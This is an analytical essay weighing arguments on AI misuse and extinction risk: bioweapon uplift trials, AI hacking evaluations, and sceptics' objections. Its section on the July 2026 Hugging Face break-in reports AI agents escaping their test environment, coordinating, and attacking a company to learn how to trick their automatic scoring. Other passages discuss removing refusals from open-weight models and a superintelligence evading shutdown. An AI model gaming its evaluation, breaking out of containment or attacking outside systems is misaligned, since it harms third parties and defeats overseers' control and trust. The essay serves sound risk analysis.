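An argument about misuse often starts when someone says that a chatbot could help people build weapons they couldn't have built alone. Others reply that the information is already online, that practical skill is the real obstacle, and that a chatbot's refusals only annoy honest users.

Nuclear weapons are the sceptics' best example. Programmers who complain about Claude's refusals point out that the physics is in textbooks, whereas enriching uranium takes a huge industrial plant that other governments would notice. Even perfect advice wouldn't remove the need for that plant. Biological weapons need far less equipment, so the argument about them is mainly about skill. Sceptics often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use anthrax failed. The case can also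 support the other side, because a group with money, a laboratory and unsolved technical problems might benefit a great deal from a patient expert adviser. People who worry about misuse therefore compare a chatbot to a tutor rather than a library. Sceptics answer that chatbots make things up and that a beginner can't tell when they do.

The LessWrong user 1a3orn made a more careful sceptical case in *Propaganda or Science*, a post against banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. 1a3orn argued that if lack of knowledge makes up only 0.1 per cent of the difficulty of making an effective bioweapon, a model can remove no more than that 0.1 per cent, and banning open models would achieve little.

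This argument adds up difficulty like hours of work. If an attack takes 1,000 hours and a model saves one of them, the model hardly matters. But an attack may be more like a series of steps, each of which stops some people. Suppose 10 per cent of the people who try can work out what to do, and 1 in 100 of those can then do it in a laboratory. One in 1,000 succeeds. If a model raises the 10 per cent to 50, five in 1,000 succeed, even though the laboratory work is no easier. The model's effect therefore depends on how many would-be attackers fail today because they don't know what to do. If nearly all of them already get past that step, as 1a3orn's example implies, a model that explains it better would add almost nothing.

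One reader replied to the post that the models of the time did not seem very helpful for bioterrorism, and that the existing papers lacked the controlled experiments needed to find out. The reader also thought that 1a3orn had understated the overall case for risk. LessWrong users evidently valued the post, a criticism argued in their own style. It has 193 points on the site's *Open Source AI* page, which collects writing on the subject, about three times as many as the posts listed around it.

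Open-weight models make the disagreement more urgent because their developers can't withdraw them and users can remove their refusals. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to the blog that r/slatestarcodex grew up around, puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the leading closed ones. It treats misuse as a more troubling consequence of open weights than an AI takeover, because the makers of closed models would have those six months to spot a takeover risk and prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, measured the gap in hacking ability. An open-weight model it tested in 2026 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. A closed model's refusals may therefore delay a determined attacker by only about half a year,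 although defenders can use that time to repair their systems.

The complaint that refusals hinder honest users has some support too. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security staff wanted AI models to help them investigate. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff instead ran an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai on their own machines and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. This drawback is real but hard to weigh against the benefits of refusals, because the attacks they prevent don't appear in incident reports.

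### How to measure a model's help

Both sides are arguing about marginal uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with existing tools such as a search engine. To measure it, researchers give one group a model and the internet, give another group the internet alone, and compare the shares that succeed. If 20 per cent succeed with the internet alone and 30 per cent with the model, researchers can express the result as a difference of 10 percentage points or a ratio of 1.5.

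When success is rare, the same increase in its likelihood can look small as a difference and large as a ratio. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. On average, one attack succeeds per century. If a model makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed, the difference is only 4 in 100,000, which sounds negligible, but the average wait between successes falls from 100 years to 20. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Estimating the danger also requires knowing how many people try and how much damage a successful attack does.

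A study can't measure uplift without a comparison group that has no chatbot. If people given a chatbot learn something dangerous, researchers can't otherwise tell whether they would have learnt it from a search engine. 1a3orn made this objection to the early research on bioterrorism, and the reader who thought the post understated the risk agreed.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory,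 working on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how.

The trial was unusually rigorous. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success in advance, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used a model. The models also ran without the safety filters that companies normally add, so the filters can't explain a poor result.

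The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of those who could use models did so, compared with five of those who had only the internet.

| Outcome | With models | Internet alone | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Growing cells (one of the three) | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | +17.2 points | 1.28 |

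Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Two more in the group with models would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

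The evidence that models helped is stronger for growing cells. Chance could still explain the gap among all participants, but probably not among those who attended at least 35 sessions. That second result was one of several comparisons, though, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by luck. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner than those without.

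After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill. They estimated that a person with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind as a person without it (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that there is an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. Choosing the analysis after seeing the results left some room to pick a flattering method, but the other versions they tried gave broadly similar estimates.

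The same statistical model estimates a ratio of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, so multiplying the 1.4 across a project would be a mistake. Three independent steps with a ratio of 1.4 each would give 2.7.

Both sides can cite this trial honestly, but it did not settle the matter. Sceptics can point out that access to the best models of the day, without safety filters, did not increase the number of novices who completed the sequence. People who are worried can reply that the best estimate is still a gain of about 40 per cent per task, and that a larger share of people with models reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But claiming that the trial showed no uplift treats a failure to detect an effect as proof that there is none, and quoting the 40 per cent gain without its interval leaves out the possibility that models made people slightly worse.

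The trial gives some support to the argument about practical skill. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent on AISI's biology questions, and the leading models now score far higher, but AISI adds that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory help a PhD researcher can give. Both groups of Hong's participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People with models found them less useful as the weeks passed, while people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped. The models often gave wrong answers on the hardest planning task, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

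Five people succeeded with only the internet, which supports the argument that the information is already online. Their success isn't reassuring, because they had no teacher and almost no experience. However, the researchers provided the laboratory and supplies, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. None of the participants showed they could carry out a whole project on their own.

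The trial is much weaker evidence about newer models and skilled users. Its participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025 and got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Trained biologists might benefit more from a model, because they ask better questions and spot wrong answers, or less, because they need less help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

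AISI has reported much larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet. This doesn't contradict Hong's trial, because writing a workable plan and carrying it out are different tasks. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, as it could mean a rise from 2 to 10 per cent or from 15 to 75. AISI's internal studies also found that novices with access to AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That finding alone doesn't show that AI helped, since a few of Hong's novices succeeded without it.

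### What the developers decided

AI companies use marginal uplift in their safety rules. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "High" in biology if it could help people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition. Two months earlier, Anthropic had similarly adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

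Anthropic has since separated help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones, and OpenAI's framework makes a similar distinction between its High and Critical levels. A model that helps beginners reproduce a known weapon increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, but one that helps experts design a new weapon could make the worst attack deadlier. Hong's trial is relevant only to the first danger.

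Anthropic argues that cheaper materials and standard equipment have made supplies less of an obstacle, and that AI lowers the barriers to information and know-how. Hong's trial can't test the claim about supplies, because the researchers provided them. Its best estimate is that AI gives a modest gain in know-how, with wide uncertainty.

Outside specialists and government institutes, including AISI, have tested some of these models before release, but each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. Readers can't easily check those decisions, partly because publishing the most dangerous questions and answers would spread the information the safeguards are supposed to protect. Hong's trial is a rough outside check on Anthropic's decision, because Claude Opus 4 was among the models its participants could use. The trial neither confirms nor refutes the decision. Anthropic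 had said only that it couldn't rule out a serious effect, and with nine successes, Hong and colleagues couldn't rule one out either.

### Hacking, where the evidence moved fastest

The argument about practical skill is much weaker for hacking. An AI system can only advise someone working in a laboratory, but it can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, because the work takes place on computers.

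In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic said that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company had detected the operation that September. This was misuse in the ordinary sense, since people wanted the attack and chose the targets.

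Many security professionals were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. In Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card calls it "a marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check their networks for the same attackers, and that the techniques were all standard and already detectable. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes an offensive security specialist, djnn, who complained that outsiders could verify very little of the report. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of trying to get open models "regulated out of existence". Under Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), one commenter argued that if Claude really understood context, as Anthropic claimed, it would have known that it was helping criminals.

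Anthropic's own account supports some of the doubts about how independently Claude had worked. In the CyberScoop article *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the software that directed Claude and that this had been the hardest part. People also checked Claude's output between stages, with good reason, since it sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated what it had found. Klein still thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI. He said Anthropic had shared the technical traces privately with companies and researchers.

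The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures Claude's share of the work, not uplift. If ordinary software could have done most of the same steps, Claude added little. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that nobody yet knew which tasks AI had really sped up and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Klein's estimate of ten people is closer to a measure of uplift, but it is one employee's guess about a product his company sells.

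Card raised another doubt about uplift. He complained that many organisations fail at basics such as good passwords and software updates, so attackers already get in with simple scripts. If targets are that easy, AI can't do much to improve the odds of a single attempt, but it could still let the same people make many more.

### The 2026 tests

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, saying it was too good at hacking for general release. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, suggests that Anthropic was making claims about an unreleased model to build hype. This time an outside body could test the model.

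AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the second, a model had to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

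A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the model finished the same network in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network three times. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the difference between three successes and six is weak evidence of a difference in ability. The evidence that models are improving is stronger, because it comes from many models and tasks.

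AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months (nearly threefold growth in a year), and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (nearly sixfold). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. But AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of them, so it could not measure their limits precisely.

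AISI's networks had no defenders watching them, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so these results don't show what would happen in an attack on a well-protected company. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Such networks are common, as Card's complaint about passwords suggests. The tests also measure what a model can do when someone directs it to attack. They have no comparison group of people working without AI, so they can't measure marginal uplift as Hong's trial did, though almost anything the model achieves is uplift for a person with no hacking skills.

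Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and distinguished between finding weaknesses in software and building attacks that exploit them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build attacks, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI also found that the claim that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 came partly from comparisons that used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

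The evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding weaknesses is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded in May 2026 was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and people who search harder find more. In curl, widely used software that experts and earlier AI tools had already examined closely, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Willison (2026) had written in April, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, that AISI's tests backed up Anthropic's claims about finding weaknesses, but Epoch AI later described this as the least supported part of the claims.

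The sceptics of November 2025 were right to ask for verifiable evidence, and much of it has since arrived. They can still argue that Anthropic exaggerated the advance, but it is much harder to argue that AI is of little use to hackers. If the gap AISI measured holds, open-weight models should match the April version of Mythos Preview at hacking between August and November 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

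During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to. Forum users often cite the attack as an example of misuse, but nobody was misusing the models. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.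 The agents already had a way to produce answers to the test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

The evidence is much better than it was for the espionage campaign in 2025, when Anthropic was the only public source and didn't name the victims. In 2026 Hugging Face disclosed the attack before it knew who was behind it. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, and Hugging Face published a technical account the following week. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Their investigation was not fully independent, because OpenAI had asked for it, supplied the data and limited it to one week in July. Both groups also specialise in AI safety. One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned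 Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

AISI had been unable to say how its results would carry over to real companies, but the break-in showed that AI agents can get into one. It did not show what a criminal could do with a public chatbot, because the agents had advantages an ordinary criminal would lack. One of the models was an unreleased prototype, OpenAI had left off the safeguards it puts on public products, and some agents had far larger computing budgets than its customers can buy.

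The two dangers also call for different precautions. OpenAI responded to the July break-in by watching its agents more closely and isolating its tests better, but those measures wouldn't stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home. Refusals and customer checks are meant to stop people with bad intentions, and no such person was behind the break-in.

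## Reasons for dismissing the concern, and how they hold up

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, listed more than thirty objections to that view in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). Some skeptics deny the danger, for instance because they think superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) is impossible, or that we could always turn it off. Others accept that the danger may exist but think it is too far in the future to matter, or that something else matters more. Another objection is that the outcome would be good because the smarter beings should win. An answer to one objection may not answer another. For example, proof that superintelligence is possible wouldn't persuade someone who thinks war or hunger should come first.

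Yampolskiy's two surveys of AI risk scepticism are more useful for listing the objections than for judging them. In the first, he compares people who reject AI risk with people who deny climate change, and defines sceptics as those who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". But many people join that community because they already believe in the danger, whereas the consensus on climate change rests on more than a century of measurements. He also argues that AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on AI safety, just as an expert on cement isn't necessarily an expert on emergency exits. That's true, but counting only safety specialists leaves out many of the doubters. He concedes that the evidence is weaker for future systems, because nobody can test them yet. The second, a longer survey from 2023 written with Vemir Ambartsoumean and also called *AI Risk Skepticism*,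 sorts the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presupposes that they are mistaken.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, treats fewer objections more carefully. It restates each of three objections as numbered premises, so readers can see which premise they reject. One objection concerns distraction from present harms, and the other two concern people's ability to prevent a disaster.

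### Speculation

Sceptics often say that the extinction claim is untestable speculation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for this problem in the academic literature by searching two large scholarly databases in September 2024. They found 233 entries on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant results. At least two of the three read each paper.

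Many papers linked dangerous AI to consciousness or self-awareness without showing how a machine would acquire either. Estimates of probabilities and dates were very common. One author gave human-level AI a 5 per cent chance of arriving within a few years and assumed it would threaten humanity's existence as soon as it arrived. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and political conditions such a system would need. Bareis and colleagues think the numbers give guesses an "aura of perceived objectivity", and that no one can prove or disprove the futures these papers predict.

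The criticism of the numbers is fair, but the criticism about consciousness matters less than it seems to, because the usual argument for loss of control requires only that a system pursue a goal effectively, whether or not it feels anything. The sample also leaves out reports by AI companies and safety institutes, which contain many of the experiments. And finding bad arguments for a claim in 81 papers doesn't show that the claim is false. Bareis and colleagues nonetheless conclude that these futures are "wishful worries", meaning problems we would prefer to the ones we have.

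They also praise a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that AI could improve itself at an ever-increasing rate because hardware progress is slowing and research is getting harder. Both trends can be measured, so if they count against the prediction, at least part of it can be tested against evidence.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces much of the speculation to science fiction, religious longing and the technology industry's habit of overpromising. Science fiction may explain why people find an idea attractive, but that doesn't make the idea wrong. Grba's objection about vagueness is stronger. Researchers don't agree on what "artificial general intelligence" means, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in Grba's reading, describes how a superintelligent program might take over without explaining how it would come to exist. Grba also sees no reason to expect software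 with a fixed goal to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't require this, because it rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system would seek power as a means to whatever goal it already has.

The usual reply to the charge of speculation is that risk assessment often has to come before the event. In 1975, a study for the American government put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, although no large commercial reactor of the kind it covered had melted down. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. So a risk can be worth assessing before it has a precedent. But the reactor engineers could estimate the risk for a whole plant by combining failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, and nobody has such rates for the steps that would lead to an AI takeover.

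People can only guess at each step, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did in 2021. He was in effect answering an objection that Yampolskiy quotes from Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who says that doomsday scenarios need a long series of ifs and that the failure of any one of them would prevent the disaster. Carlsmith estimated six steps up to the year 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

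- People can build AI that plans and acts strategically: 65 per cent.
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80 per cent.
- Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use: 40 per cent.
- Some systems seek power in seriously harmful ways: 65 per cent.
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

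Shermer is right that every extra "if" lowers the total, but the six figures still multiply to about 5 per cent, and other routes to disaster would add to that. The total also depends heavily on opinion. Changing both 40s to 20 would lower it to 1.3 per cent, and changing both to 60 would raise it to 11.6. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to over 10 per cent. Because the six figures are guesses, the exercise doesn't measure the risk, but it is useful for finding the step that two people disagree about.

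Some sceptics accept that the danger is possible in principle but say it's too early to work on it. In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared such work to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Others compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that people are already putting huge resources into ever more capable AI, so a better comparison would be planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Littman's objection is weaker now than it was in 2015 because researchers can study today's AI agents, including those that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026, though nobody knows how well the lessons will carry over to much more capable systems.

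### Likely, possible and "Pascal's mugging"

Two people can agree on the evidence and still misunderstand each other because one is asking how likely a disaster is and the other how bad it could be. In *Worst Cases* (2006), the sociologist Lee Clarke called these probabilistic and possibilistic thinking. NASA thought possibilistically in 2003, when it sent its Galileo probe to burn up in Jupiter's atmosphere to keep it from crashing into the moon Europa and contaminating it with microbes from Earth. A crash was unlikely, but the probe was nearly out of fuel, so NASA lost little by destroying it. Clarke wanted people to consider worst cases alongside probabilities.

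Knowing that a disaster is possible is rarely enough to decide what to do, because each option usually has a worst case. AI might kill everyone, but a world that gave up AI might fail to stop a plague that AI could have helped cure. People choosing between expensive precautions need at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, accuse people who worry about extinction of ignoring probability. They compare the worry to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that believing in God is rational because hell is infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even a tiny chance of hell outweighs every ordinary concern.

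"Pascal's mugging", a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a similar problem with finite numbers. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill an enormous number of people. You are almost certain he's lying, but however small a chance you give his story, he can name enough victims to make paying look like the better bet. Most people refuse to pay and conclude that something is wrong with the calculation.

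A 5 per cent chance of extinction is a different kind of case. One test is to count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, so that nobody can win the argument by assuming a larger number of victims. Multiplying 8 billion by the probability of extinction gives the expected number of deaths, which is the average over many imagined repetitions.

| Threat | Assumed chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
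| The mugger's magic | 1 in a trillion trillion | Practically none |
| An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, this century | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| AI, superforecasters' median in 2022 | 0.38% | 30 million |
| AI, researchers' median in 2023 | 5% | 400 million |

The mugger's threat disappears once he can't make up victims, while the AI figures remain enormous. The last of those figures overstates the number of deaths, because the researchers' 5 per cent also covers futures in which people survive but lose control. One in 20 isn't a tiny probability in ordinary life either, since few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

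Richards and colleagues point out that society spends relatively little on stopping asteroids. But a 5 per cent risk would be 50,000 times as large as the asteroid risk in the table, and governments still track asteroids. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one to change its orbit. The comparison therefore supports doing less about AI only if the chance of extinction from AI is also tiny. Richards and colleagues call the scenario "extremely unlikely", but they need a separate argument to show this.

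None of this shows that the 5 per cent figure is well founded. The multiplication works with any probability, and if the true chance were 1 in 10 million, it would give 800 expected deaths. The mugger could also claim that his story had a 5 per cent chance of being true, and we would still ask him for evidence. The researchers' figure is the median of survey answers that can change a great deal with the wording of the question.

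The charge of Pascal's mugging fits some arguments. For example, someone might argue that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction should outweigh poverty and disease, because trillions of people could live in the future. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of the imagined loss.

### Could people stop it in time?

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and give it three premises:

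1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, its control of the resources it needs, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and people's ability to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The argument's conclusion is that people can prevent the disaster by making the right decisions.

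Richards and colleagues give the best version of this argument. AI needs people to mine metals, make chips, and build and maintain power plants. Until machines can do all of that, a superintelligence that killed everyone would soon stop working, and it would presumably be clever enough to know this. Robots are improving much more slowly than software, so Richards and colleagues expect full automation to take a long time, with plenty of chances to stop.

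Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. This shows why control might be difficult, but the argument depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that is better than people at everything, including deception, will by definition usually outwit them. The argument applies less to a system that is better at some things and worse at others. It also doesn't fully answer the point about resources, since an AI with money and stolen passwords would still need people to repair power stations, and would have to keep paying or deceiving them. That might be possible, but it would also give the AI a reason to keep those people alive, at least for a while.

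The reply is more convincing about the decision to build such a system. People would have to recognise in advance that an AI would be dangerous and agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and companies lose money if they stop while their competitors continue. None of the leading AI companies joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

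The attack on Hugging Face gives both sides something to cite. OpenAI took a week after the breach to learn that its own agents were responsible, which is awkward for anyone who relies on people noticing. Yet people did then contain the agents. Neither fact tells us much about a system that is far better at hiding. (Schmidt has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of misuse.)

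According to the Argument from Human Frailty, the third argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are careless, greedy, ignorant or malicious, so reducing those failings would reduce the risk. Its conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers in particular, because we already have other reasons to reduce those failings.

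Swoboda and colleagues mainly dispute the last step, because knowing which human failings matter most requires studying how a takeover might happen. They also suspect that the first step is true only because "frailty" can cover any mistake, which would make it hardly informative. The argument is still right that better security, testing and regulation are worth having even if superintelligence never arrives. That is a reason to begin with measures that would help either way, but it doesn't show that those measures will be enough.

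### Distraction

Many critics of the extinction claim care less about whether it is true than about the problems it draws attention away from. Richards and colleagues note that governments pass only so many laws a year and that funders and researchers also have limited time and money. If politicians spend a session debating superintelligence, they may not get round to surveillance or biased software. Richards and colleagues object to making extinction risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't want research on it to stop.

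Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the Distraction Argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

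The second premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI is doing now.

They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the increased worry. Executives were influential in many industries long before anyone discussed extinction from AI. As for politicians, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes in September 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. (A year later he signed a milder law on such risks, so that example is weaker now.)

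These replies show that critics haven't proved their claim, but they don't disprove it. Swoboda and colleagues cite a December 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving money. Those trends rule out a collapse of interest. But if an organisation's income rose from $10 million to $12 million and would otherwise have risen to $15 million, the distraction cost it $3 million. To detect such a loss, researchers would need to know what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

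Experiments can provide such a comparison for individual readers. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in *PNAS* in April 2025. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared the groups' concerns.

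The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but didn't make them less worried about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, which still worried them much more. This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of concern, so that fear of extinction reduces fear of discrimination. In national polls, too, extinction usually ranks below more immediate dangers.

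The experiments can't show whether talk of extinction diverts money or laws. Survey respondents can express strong concern about both dangers, but a foundation can't give the same money to two causes, and a parliamentary committee can't spend the same hour on two hearings. Politicians and funders also hear from lobbyists and advisers for years, which may affect them differently from a few headlines. Researchers would have to track budgets, staff and parliamentary time to find out.

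Some trade-offs are real. Richards and colleagues say that limits on openly released models might help prevent a networked AI from escaping control but could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues concede that a regulator focused on present harms might prioritize removing bias from training data, which would be ineffective on some views of extinction risk. Other measures, such as outside testing, could help with both present harms and extinction risk. The complaint about distraction is therefore more convincing when critics name the measure that people are neglecting.

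Even if concern about extinction does distract from other problems, the extinction claim could still be true. If the chance really were 5 per cent, most people would accept giving other problems less attention, as they do when a government sets aside its ordinary business to deal with an epidemic. Critics who call the attention wasteful usually assume that the chance is much lower, so they also have to argue for that.

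### False alarms

In December 2024 the investor Sarah Guo told a conference that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Some Victorian doctors did think the speed and jolting of trains injured the brain and caused bouts of madness, and by-laws put "insane persons" in separate carriages. People had better reason to fear electricity. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on the overhead wires in New York, and after several such accidents the public demanded that the companies bury the wires. Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, staged public electrocutions of animals to campaign against his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current.

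Guo's examples were fears of madness, fire and electric shocks. A recent search for anyone who had expected trains or electricity to destroy the world found nobody, though the searcher, who was worried about AI, spent only a few hours looking and could easily have missed one or two obscure predictions. Still, Guo's examples show that people exaggerate local dangers, which is a weaker reason to doubt warnings of extinction than a record of false extinction warnings would be.

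Two later scares are closer to the AI case. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, fearing it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists examined the idea and agreed that there was no danger. AI researchers have reached no such agreement. The Y2K bug, which threatened to disrupt computers on 1 January 2000, is harder to classify. Almost nothing happened, but programmers had spent years repairing systems, and their work may have prevented a disaster. But countries that had done much less also had few problems.

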